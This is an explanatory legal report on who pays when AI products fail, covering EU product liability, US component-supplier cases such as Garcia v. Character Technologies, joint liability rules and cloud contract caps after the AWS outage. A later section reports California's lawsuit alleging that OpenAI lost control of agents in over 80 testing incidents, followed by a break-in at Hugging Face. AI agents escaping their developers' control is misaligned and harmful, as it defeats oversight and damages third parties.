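A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law determines which changes are substantial. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and creates a new danger or increases the risk.

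The Belgian hospital might qualify as a manufacturer if its IT department rewrote the system prompt so that the assistant also decided which patients could go home. Its public status would not exempt it, because the Directive also covers products made for publicly funded services. But the hospital would not be liable for the dropped alert if it proved that the defect lay in a part it had not changed.

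A host that compresses an open-weight model until it makes dangerous mistakes might also count as a manufacturer, even if it used far too little computing power to become the model's provider under the AI Act. The developer's position is less clear. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 expressly allows modification, and if a court treated the licence as consent, Moonshot might still be considered in control of a version it had never seen. That would be harsh, and a court could reasonably require more specific consent than a public licence.

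The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. vLLM's volunteers would therefore owe the patient nothing for a bug in their parser. A company that builds the software into a commercial product is liable instead, so a host that uses vLLM takes on the risk of its bugs.

It is harder to tell whether the Directive covers companies that publish models for free. Putting software on a public repository does not in itself count as supplying it commercially, but it can if the company does so as part of its business. Januschewsky, who is about to start testing his first app for other users, is not certain but suspects that software supplied in a business context is covered even if it is free. Moonshot sells access to the same models it gives away, so it could well fall under the Directive. Its licence disclaims all liability, but a company that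 is liable under the Directive cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

### Proving the case without the logs

The patient knows that the hospital used an assistant, that no doctor came for two hours and that his kidneys are damaged, but he does not know about the parser. Once he has sued and presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must be able to order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require them to compile the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which may mean creating new documents. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees the documents.

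According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government acknowledges that this goes further than its existing rules on producing documents. But the duty covers only evidence that a defendant has at its disposal, and the Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If the patient sues only the integrator, he will get its record of the request and the answer. To get the launch command and raw output under the Directive, he would also have to sue the Virginia host, which may no longer have them.

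The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

The second could be useful against an integrator that kept no records. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging, and the AI Act will require logging in triage systems from December 2027. The third would fit if a test on stored cases showed that no alert ever got through Virginia.

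If the defect is established and the harm is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes the causal link too. Organ damage is a typical result of late treatment for sepsis. The defendants can rebut the presumption, for instance with blood tests showing that the patient's kidneys had already failed when he arrived.

A further presumption applies in complex cases. If the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link despite disclosure, he needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. He does not have to explain how the AI system works to prove this difficulty. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive because member states generally cannot make its rules stricter or looser.

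These rules help the patient most against the integrator, because the product failed whether the model never produced the alert or the host dropped it. He does not need to know which layer was at fault unless he claims against the host. If Virginia had lost only 5% of its alerts, the chance that the host caused this failure would be about 49%, as calculated earlier. The Directive does not define "likely", and a court that took it to mean more than half would reject the claim against the host.

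### Dividing €400,000

Suppose a court values the patient's loss at €400,000 and finds all three companies liable, the developer because it did not tell hosts about its new markers. For claims between the companies, the court assigns 20% of the loss to the integrator, 20% to the developer and 60% to the host.

The patient can ignore these shares because liability is joint and several. He sues the integrator, which pays him the full €400,000 and then seeks recourse from the others. The developer pays its €80,000. The host's share is €240,000, but its contract with the integrator caps its liability at €50,000. The integrator is left with:

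€400,000 − €80,000 − €50,000 = €270,000

It pays its own €80,000 share plus €190,000 of the host's share. It therefore bears 67.5% of the loss although it is 20% responsible, while the host, which is 60% responsible, bears 12.5%.

The cap does not bind the patient, who is not a party to the contract. If he sued the host instead, it would have to pay him €400,000 and could recover €80,000 from each of the other two, unless its contract also made the integrator cover claims by third parties:

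| Company | Share of responsibility | Final cost if the integrator pays the patient | Final cost if the host pays the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | 20% | €270,000 | €80,000 |
| Developer | 20% | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| Host | 60% | €50,000 | €240,000 |

The patient gets the same amount whoever bears the €190,000, so he will usually choose the defendant that is easiest to sue, which here is the Dutch company. If the integrator were bankrupt, the patient could collect everything from the others. Joint and several liability puts the risk of an insolvent or unreachable company on the other defendants, though a different rule could divide the loss differently.

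The cap might not hold. The Directive leaves recourse to national law, with one exception for small software firms. The manufacturer of the whole product cannot claim from the company that supplied a software component if that company was micro or small when it launched the component and the manufacturer agreed to waive recourse. If the developer were small and had such a waiver, the integrator would bear €350,000. The integrator could argue that lawmakers meant to protect only small firms in this way, not large hosts. The host would reply that the Directive bans liability limits only towards the injured person. The host's reading fits the text better, but caps are unenforceable after gross negligence under some national laws.

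An integrator can reduce this risk in advance. Reed Smith advises companies to check their insurance and to review the terms in their supplier contracts on recourse and access to the information they would need to defend a claim. Raising the host's cap to €240,000 would be worth up to €190,000 to the triage integrator in a case like this one.

### Losses and errors the Directive does not cover

Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they never use for work. The patient can claim his medical costs and lost income. Compensation for pain depends on Belgian law. National law cannot cap the total.

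The hospital cannot claim for the extra staff time, because it is not a natural person. If a health insurer paid for the patient's treatment, it may be able to take over that part of his claim.

Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not support a claim on their own. The Danish employee whose medical letter leaked would still have to claim under the GDPR. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents: a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not for money the agent loses. Customers who paid for Claude's degraded answers in 2025 would have had no claim either, unless a bad answer had led to one of the listed harms.

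Information is not a product, which could matter for AI systems that only give advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed harmful health advice. If the triage assistant had shown the nurse a wrong recommendation, its maker might try to rely on that case. The patient would answer that the assistant is software designed to assess him, and that the mistake arose when it ran. This argument seems stronger, since the Directive expressly covers software and was partly a response to AI. The dropped page raises no such problem, because the assistant failed to act.

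Other laws can make a company liable for what its AI writes. A Munich court ruled in June 2026 that Google's AI summaries are Google's own statements. Companies can often avoid liability for content they pass on from others, but this is much harder for their own statements. Google develops the model, runs it and publishes the summaries, so the ruling does not settle how to divide responsibility when separate firms do these things. An integrator that shows answers from another developer's model under its own brand could face the same argument.

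### Which court and whose law

The Directive does not settle where the patient can sue. Under the EU's Brussels I Regulation, he can sue the Dutch integrator in the Netherlands, where it is based, or in Belgium, where he was injured. The regulation generally leaves jurisdiction over the American companies to Belgian law, which allows a Belgian court to hear a claim over damage suffered in Belgium. If the Virginia host has no assets in Europe, the patient would need an American court to enforce a Belgian judgment against it.

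Another EU regulation, Rome II, determines which country's law applies to claims that do not arise from a contract. For defective products, it first applies the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the company marketed the product there. The integrator sold the assistant in Belgium, so Belgian law governs the claim against it. A Dutch court would apply a 1973 Hague convention instead of Rome II, but the convention also leads to Belgian law.

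Under Rome II, if a company could not reasonably foresee that its product, or one of the same type, would be on sale in that country, the law of the company's own country applies instead. A developer that sells its model worldwide could hardly rely on this exception. The Virginia host has a better chance, because it dealt only with a Dutch customer and may never have heard of the hospital. If it succeeded, American law would apply to the claim against it, so the Product Liability Directive would not apply and the rules on component suppliers would be different.

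Claims between the companies may fall under more than one country's law. Under Rome II, the law that governed the integrator's liability to the patient, here Belgian law, also governs its right of recourse against the other companies. But the cap on the host's liability is a contract term, and the contract may choose the law of an American state. A Belgian court could find the host 60% responsible and still have to apply American law to decide whether the host pays more than €50,000.

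### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for cases like this, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue under national rules that require fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The triage patient could have used it against the hospital, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

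The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Calls to revive it grew in October 2026, after several incidents with AI agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) introduces an interview with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

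The Parliament debated the subject on 22 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

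Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act does not provide compensation for victims. The Product Liability Directive is a better reason to doubt that a second law is needed, since it already gives an injured person disclosure of evidence, presumptions that can make a claim easier to prove, and a defendant who can be liable without having been careless. It does much less for people who lose money or suffer discrimination, or whose best claim is against the organisation that used the AI.

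The Directive also leaves the gap that van Sparrentak wants to close, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have raised that defence for any model it had not yet released. The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face in any case, because it compensates only individuals. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided.

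## Garcia v. Character Technologies: Google sued as a component supplier

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. Its product liability law is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, and few courts have considered how it applies when several companies supply one AI product. A federal court in Florida faced that question in a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot.

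Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app, made by the start-up Character Technologies, lets people chat with characters played by a language model. He mostly chatted with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. His schoolwork suffered, and he quit the basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with the same character.

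His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on their requests in May 2025. Her ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), presents the facts as Garcia alleged them, because at this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

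Garcia argued that the app's design was defective because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had many characters that insisted they were real people. Her claims included product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

The companies replied that the app was a service, not a product. Conway held that it was a product where the harm came from the app's design, but not where it came from the ideas or expressions in it. She rejected only one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

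### The rule on component suppliers

Google did not make or distribute the app, so Garcia argued that it had supplied a component. The Florida rule on component suppliers follows section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. A company that sells a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

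- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The company substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The first situation resembles the EU's rule for component makers. The second can make a supplier liable even if its own part works perfectly.

The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) shows why the rule has limits. A metal press crushed the hand of a worker at a microwave oven factory. Komatsu, which made the press, had fitted it with a light curtain, an infrared safety device that stops the machine when something blocks the beam. Another company had designed the production line to the factory's specifications, and the layout put a robot in the path of the beam. The line could run only with the light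 curtain off. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and an appeals court asked the Tennessee court what the state's law was. The Tennessee court adopted section 5.

The official comments on section 5 explain that a supplier would otherwise have to become expert enough to review the decisions of the company responsible for the whole product. Examples of substantial participation in the comments include designing a component specifically for the product, helping to modify the product to fit the component, and playing a large role in choosing the component. Building a component to the buyer's specifications does not count, and neither does technical service or advice on its own.

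### Why the claims against Google went ahead

Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model. Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees worried that users would read too much meaning into the model's words. The two left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing, including specialised AI chips. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the start-up's model, and it rehired both founders.

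Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google part in the app. Conway agreed that using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not make Google a supplier. She cited a case in which a generic drug maker had copied a brand-name company's label, and the copied label did not count as a component from that company. But Garcia also alleged that Google had built the first version of Character.AI's underlying model and had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. If true, that would make Google a component supplier.

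Conway's analysis of substantial participation relied heavily on the cloud services. Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips, and Conway accepted this as a sign of Google's "considerable level of involvement" in the model. Garcia also alleged that the model's humanlike manner made the app defective and led to her son's death, which covered the remaining parts of the test.

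The reasoning about chips is the weakest part of the ruling. Every company that runs its model in the cloud needs its host's chips, and that need doesn't show that the host helped design the product. Conway herself cited a Florida case in which the court found no substantial participation even though a supplier had designed car seats with the carmaker. The allegation that the model began at Google is a much better reason to keep Google in the case.

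Garcia's second theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it. Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models could support a finding of knowledge. On assistance, the Supreme Court had decided in 2023 that Twitter did not substantially assist ISIS by letting it use a platform open to everyone. Conway distinguished Google's cloud services because Google offered them only to highly sophisticated customers and had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. By that reasoning, a host that sells everyone the same service is less likely to be liable than one that tailors its service to a customer.

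A Google spokesperson told Law360 that Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed any component of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying the app's digital infrastructure. Bergman was reading the ruling broadly, since Conway also relied on the model's origins.

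### What the judge left open

Conway did not decide whether Google had supplied a component or whether the app had caused Sewell's death. She also left open whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the companies could have raised the argument again. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over the two founders.

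The companies agreed on 7 January 2026 to settle before trial, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reports that the settlements also covered lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The 90 days ended in early April, but there seems to be no public report that the parties finalised the agreement or returned to court.

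The ruling therefore shows only that a claim like Garcia's can survive a request to dismiss it. Other courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### Applying the rule to developers and hosts

If the hospital in the triage example were in Florida, the patient could use both parts of the rule against the companies behind the assistant:

| Supplier | Is its part defective in itself? | Did it substantially participate in the integration? |
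|---|---|---|
| Developer that sells standard access to its model | Probably not, because the model produced the alert. Poor instructions about the new tool-call markers might count as a defect | No |
| Developer whose engineers help design the paging step | The same | Probably yes |
| Host that only rents out servers, on which the integrator runs its own software | Not if the servers work | Probably not, though the patient could cite Conway's reasoning about chips |
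| Host that runs the model and the parser, as in Virginia | Yes, because the parser drops alerts | The patient does not need to prove it |
| Host that tunes the model for triage | Yes, if the tuning makes the model miss urgent patients | Probably yes, unless it only followed the integrator's specifications |

Tuning matters because a host that trains the model further on triage cases is making a component for one particular product. If the host trains the model to page doctors less often because the integrator has complained about false alarms, the model might work exactly as the host intended and still make the assistant dangerous. The second part of the rule covers this case. The host would have a much better defence if the integrator had specified the new alert rate and the host had only followed that instruction.

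A court might also decide that hosting is a service, in which case section 5 would not apply. The patient could still sue the host for negligence, but he would have to prove that it was careless and owed him a duty of care. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a useful precedent from a large data breach at the hotel company Marriott. A federal judge found that Accenture, Marriott's IT provider, owed a duty directly to Marriott's customers. An important reason was that Accenture was closely involved in running the compromised security systems. The Virginia host is closely involved in every answer the assistant gives, although unlike Accenture it may not know who the final customers are.

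### Foreseeing how others will use a model

Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, uses the law on component suppliers to work out when AI suppliers should be liable. Botero Arcila (2025), in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, recommends that courts consider:

- the relative expertise of the companies involved;
- the stage of the AI system's life at which safety measures would be most efficient;
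- the context in which somebody uses the system;
- whether a component supplier should foresee the specific use and its risks;
- how much each company contributed to the harmful outcome.

In the triage case, most of these factors count against the Virginia host, which understands parsers, could have tested its own with little effort, and dropped the alert. But the integrator knew it was selling to hospitals and could have added a check for missing calls, which would have caught the same fault at any host. The factors include no rule for weighing them against each other, so two juries could reasonably divide the blame very differently.

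In a report commissioned by Mozilla (2025), Botero Arcila proposes a baseline in which companies share liability if the injured person can show fault. Courts would make fault easier to show by giving claimants better access to evidence and by easing or shifting the burden of proof. Stricter rules, such as product liability, would apply in some cases.

Foreseeability is the hardest factor to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know how others will adapt it. Wang and colleagues add that general tests of a model's abilities are often a poor guide to how well it performs a particular task, so even a careful developer may not know how its model would do in an emergency ward. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed "intended use" means little when a system's capabilities keep changing. Requiring a developer to research and warn about every possible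 use might also make the model too expensive for most uses.

Under the usual legal rule, a company needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to organisations that use AI agents and concludes that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. The argument is weaker for a developer, whose model may be in thousands of products. Still, a developer that changes its tool-call format can foresee that some hosts will fail to read the new format, even if it has never thought about triage. In Garcia's account, Google had less of an excuse because its own employees had warned of the danger she blamed for her son's death.

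Botero Arcila's version of the test considers what a supplier *should* foresee. A test based only on what the supplier knew would reward it for not asking. Under her version, a host that advertised to hospitals could not protect itself by never asking what the hospitals' software did.

### How a jury divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

Because the case settled, no jury decided how much of the blame belonged to Google. US juries often divide blame by giving each party a percentage, as a Miami jury did in August 2025 in a case about a Tesla crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

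The jury set compensation at $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share was therefore:

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.6 million

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. Tesla's total of about $243 million is nearly twice the compensation for the victims, although the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial. Tesla later tried to reduce the punitive damages to roughly $23 million under a cap in Florida law.

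The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argued in a brief supporting Tesla that a company should not be punished on this scale for an accident that was mainly the driver's fault (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Other business groups want the court to throw out the whole verdict because, they say, it would make carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

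A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles.

Like the hospital in the triage example, McGee used a product that another company had designed and was supposed to supervise it. The verdict shows that a jury can blame the person who failed to pay attention and still make the manufacturer pay a large sum.

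### Joint or several liability

Tesla owes only its 33% share of the compensation because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. McGee's share was the other $86.4 million, but the victims cannot collect it from him because he settled with them before Tesla's trial. In some states with joint and several liability, they could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla, minus whatever McGee had already paid them.

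For the triage patient, the difference matters most if one of the companies cannot pay. Suppose he sues in the United States for negligence, and a jury values his loss at $400,000, made up of $250,000 for medical costs and lost income and $150,000 for pain. As in the EU example, the integrator and the developer are each 20% responsible and the host 60%, but the host is bankrupt.

| Rule | Example | What the patient collects |
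|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | Florida | $160,000 |
| Only a defendant more than 50% responsible can owe the whole loss | Texas | $160,000 |
| Joint liability for financial losses, separate shares for pain | California | $310,000 |
| Each defendant can owe the whole loss | Maryland | $400,000 |

In California, the patient collects the full $250,000 for his financial losses, plus 40% of the $150,000 for pain. In Texas, the result depends on which company is bankrupt. If it were the integrator instead, the patient could collect all $400,000 from the host, because the host would be more than 50% responsible. These rules are simplified. For example, California courts can hold companies that sold the same defective product jointly liable for all the damages in a strict liability case.

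Several liability also changes how the companies defend themselves. A Florida jury can assign fault to a company that is not part of the lawsuit. If the patient sued only the integrator there, each percentage point of blame shifted to the absent host would save the integrator $4,000 and cost the patient the same amount. The integrator would have to prove the host's fault, which is difficult without the host's records. Even so, the patient would be wise to sue every company in the chain from the start, including hosts he may never have heard of. Under the EU's rules, he can sue the integrator alone and leave it to find the others.

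### Liability instead of new rules

The Trump administration wants to rely on this body of law to make AI companies careful. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. In October the administration's AI task force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately.

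Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws may be too weak to deal with damage done by AI agents. There are few precedents on who pays for it or how careful a developer has to be. Courts may be slow to set more, because companies and victims often prefer to settle. Garcia's case could have produced a verdict on whether a technology supplier was liable, but it ended after one preliminary ruling on the question. The Benavides appeal may clarify how far a manufacturer is liable when a user is careless, but Tesla built both the car and Autopilot, so the case will not settle how suppliers should share liability.

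Lawyers also disagree about how strict the law should be. Garcia wanted strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. JURIST quotes Northwestern law professor John McGinnis, who argues that strict liability would discourage companies from offering AI systems that do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence as the basis for liability but borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. That doctrine lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. This could help people harmed by the model itself, but it would help the triage patient less, because the model in that case worked.

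Meanwhile, on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on existing state law, namely the Unfair Competition Law and rules on public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

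In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General rejects the idea that "rogue" AI was to blame. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set the test, so the court will not have to divide the blame among companies in a supply chain.

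California wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every person whom OpenAI's statements misled. An order to stop the practices could affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

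State legislatures have also limited defendants' ability to blame the AI. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A narrower Utah law, passed in 2024, bars businesses from defending against certain consumer protection claims by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act.

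Neither law determines which company in a chain has to pay. California lets defendants argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. In a California triage case, the integrator could not blame the assistant's autonomy but could still blame the Virginia host. The host might argue that the law does not apply to it because it only ran the model for a customer and did not develop or modify it. A court would then have to decide whether running a model counts as using it.

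## The AWS outage of October 2025: what cloud contracts pay

Most failures of hosted AI cost businesses money without injuring anyone, and how much a business can recover depends mainly on its contract with its supplier. The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 shows that this amount can be small, even though AWS found the fault and published an account of it.

### How the address record disappeared

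The outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time in DynamoDB, AWS's database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Other software finds DynamoDB through DNS, which converts a name into the numerical addresses of servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025), two kinds of program keep DynamoDB's DNS records current. The Planner draws up plans for which servers should receive traffic, and the Enactor applies them. Three Enactors run independently so that the work continues if one fails.

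That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it kept retrying, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and began deleting plans that were much older. At the same time, the slow Enactor applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address in the region, overwriting the newer one. It had checked only once, before it started, that its plan was the newest. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this emptied the address record. The deletion also blocked further updates, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

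The engineers restored it by 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40 am. But the system that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB and had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, it became overloaded, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. New servers failed to start or had no network connection. Load balancers then began removing healthy servers from use. The outage ended at 2:20 pm, about 14.5 hours after it began, although DynamoDB had been unreachable for less than three hours.

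### What AI companies told their users

The companies behind ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, both reported disruptions, according to Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025). Perplexity announced a problem six minutes after the outage began and told users 38 minutes later that AWS was the cause, according to its status log, copied in Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025). Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, also said AWS was the cause in a post reproduced in Android Central's *Massive AWS outage took down the internet for several hours* (2025).

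This first incident lasted 3 hours and 2 minutes. IsDown's *Outage in Perplexity* (2025) records a second incident later that day, which lasted about 1 hour and 41 minutes and which Perplexity also traced to AWS. Together, the two incidents lasted about 4 hours and 43 minutes, a third of the length of the AWS event. Srinivas later announced that the search engine and Comet, Perplexity's browser, had been stable for two hours, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity and Comet Browser Back Online After AWS Outage* (2025).

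Perplexity could name its host within the hour, but this did not give its customers a claim against AWS, because their contracts were with Perplexity.

### What AWS owes a customer

AWS promises a minimum monthly availability for each service and gives customers a credit on future bills if the service falls short. At the time of the outage, the standard promise was 99.99% for DynamoDB and 99.9% for Bedrock. For both, the credit was 10% of the month's charges for the service if availability was below the promise but at least 99%, 25% if it was below 99% but at least 95%, and 100% if it was below 95%.

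October has 744 hours. A service that was down for the entire event would have had a monthly availability of:

(744 − 14.5) / 744 = 98.05%

A customer that spent its whole $10,000 monthly bill on that service would get 25%, or $2,500. Few customers would get that much, because AWS calculates the credit separately for each service. DynamoDB had errors for 2 hours and 52 minutes, which put its availability at 99.61% and entitles customers to a 10% credit. Customers get no credit for servers that were already running and stayed healthy, even if their product was useless without the database.

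To compare this with a plausible loss, suppose that the triage integrator relied only on AWS in Northern Virginia and served 40 hospitals. The assistant is down for all 14.5 hours, and each hospital brings in one extra nurse at $60 an hour:

40 × 14.5 × $60 = $34,800

| How the integrator spends its $10,000 | Credit | Share of the hospitals' extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| All on a service that is down throughout | $2,500 | 7.2% |
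| All on DynamoDB | $1,000 | 2.9% |
| $2,000 on DynamoDB, $8,000 on servers that keep running | $200 | 0.6% |

The customer also has to claim the credit, with records of the failed requests, by the end of the second billing cycle after the outage. For DynamoDB, AWS counts any five-minute period in which the customer sent no requests as fully available. An integrator whose software sensibly stops retrying during an outage could therefore get a smaller credit than one whose software keeps sending requests.

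### Caps, exclusions and the chain of contracts

The credit is normally all the customer gets for an outage. AWS's standard customer agreement, as it stood in October 2025, excluded liability for indirect losses, for lost profits and revenue, and for unavailability beyond the credits. It capped any remaining liability at the fees the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

The triage integrator's cap would be $120,000, more than three times the hospitals' extra cost, but it never applies because the exclusion already rules out the claim. A customer that reads only the cap would badly overestimate its protection.

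Anthropic's standard commercial terms at the time were similar. They excluded indirect losses and lost profits, and limited other damages to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. The limits did not apply to Anthropic's promise to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims.

Such clauses are also common in ordinary software contracts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quotes one from a contract between the companies Chatham and Milhaus. It excluded indirect losses and lost profits for both sides and capped other damages at the total fees due, with three exceptions.

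A good argument for these limits is that customers know what an hour of downtime would cost them, and AWS cannot. AWS charges a hobbyist and a hospital's supplier the same price, but a customer that would lose a lot can pay for a backup. During the outage, customers that kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that an outage in the same region had taken many services offline four years earlier, so customers had reason to prepare.

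A second region does not protect against everything, however. Some of AWS's sign-in systems for other regions depend on Northern Virginia, and for about an hour and a half, some customers of its data warehouse service, Redshift, could not run queries anywhere in the world. Customers also could not have prevented the collision between the Enactors. A host that pays only a few per cent of its customers' losses has less financial reason to prevent them, although it also has its reputation to protect.

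Companies in the middle of the chain try to protect themselves with back-to-back terms, which give their customers the same rights the companies have against their own suppliers. Matching the credit percentages is not enough. Suppose each of the 40 hospitals pays the integrator $1,000 a month and the integrator copies AWS's 25% credit. After a full outage, the integrator owes the hospitals $10,000 and gets at most $2,500 from AWS, so it loses at least $7,500. Each hospital gets $250 towards the $870 it spent on the extra nurse.

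If the integrator had instead promised to cover the hospitals' staff costs, it would owe $34,800 and be left with $32,300 of the loss. To avoid any shortfall, it would have to limit its total payments to whatever it recovered from AWS. Few hospitals should accept that, since they did not choose the host. (None of these limits binds an injured patient, who did not sign the contracts.)

### Delta v. CrowdStrike: when a cap may fail

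Courts in many places will not let a liability cap protect a company that caused the loss deliberately or through gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. Delta Air Lines is relying on this exception in its lawsuit against the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software detects attacks on computers and runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines (2024) alleged in its complaint that Microsoft had certified a package that defined 20 fields, and that the update added a 21st, which made Falcon try to read memory it was not allowed to access. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them one by one.

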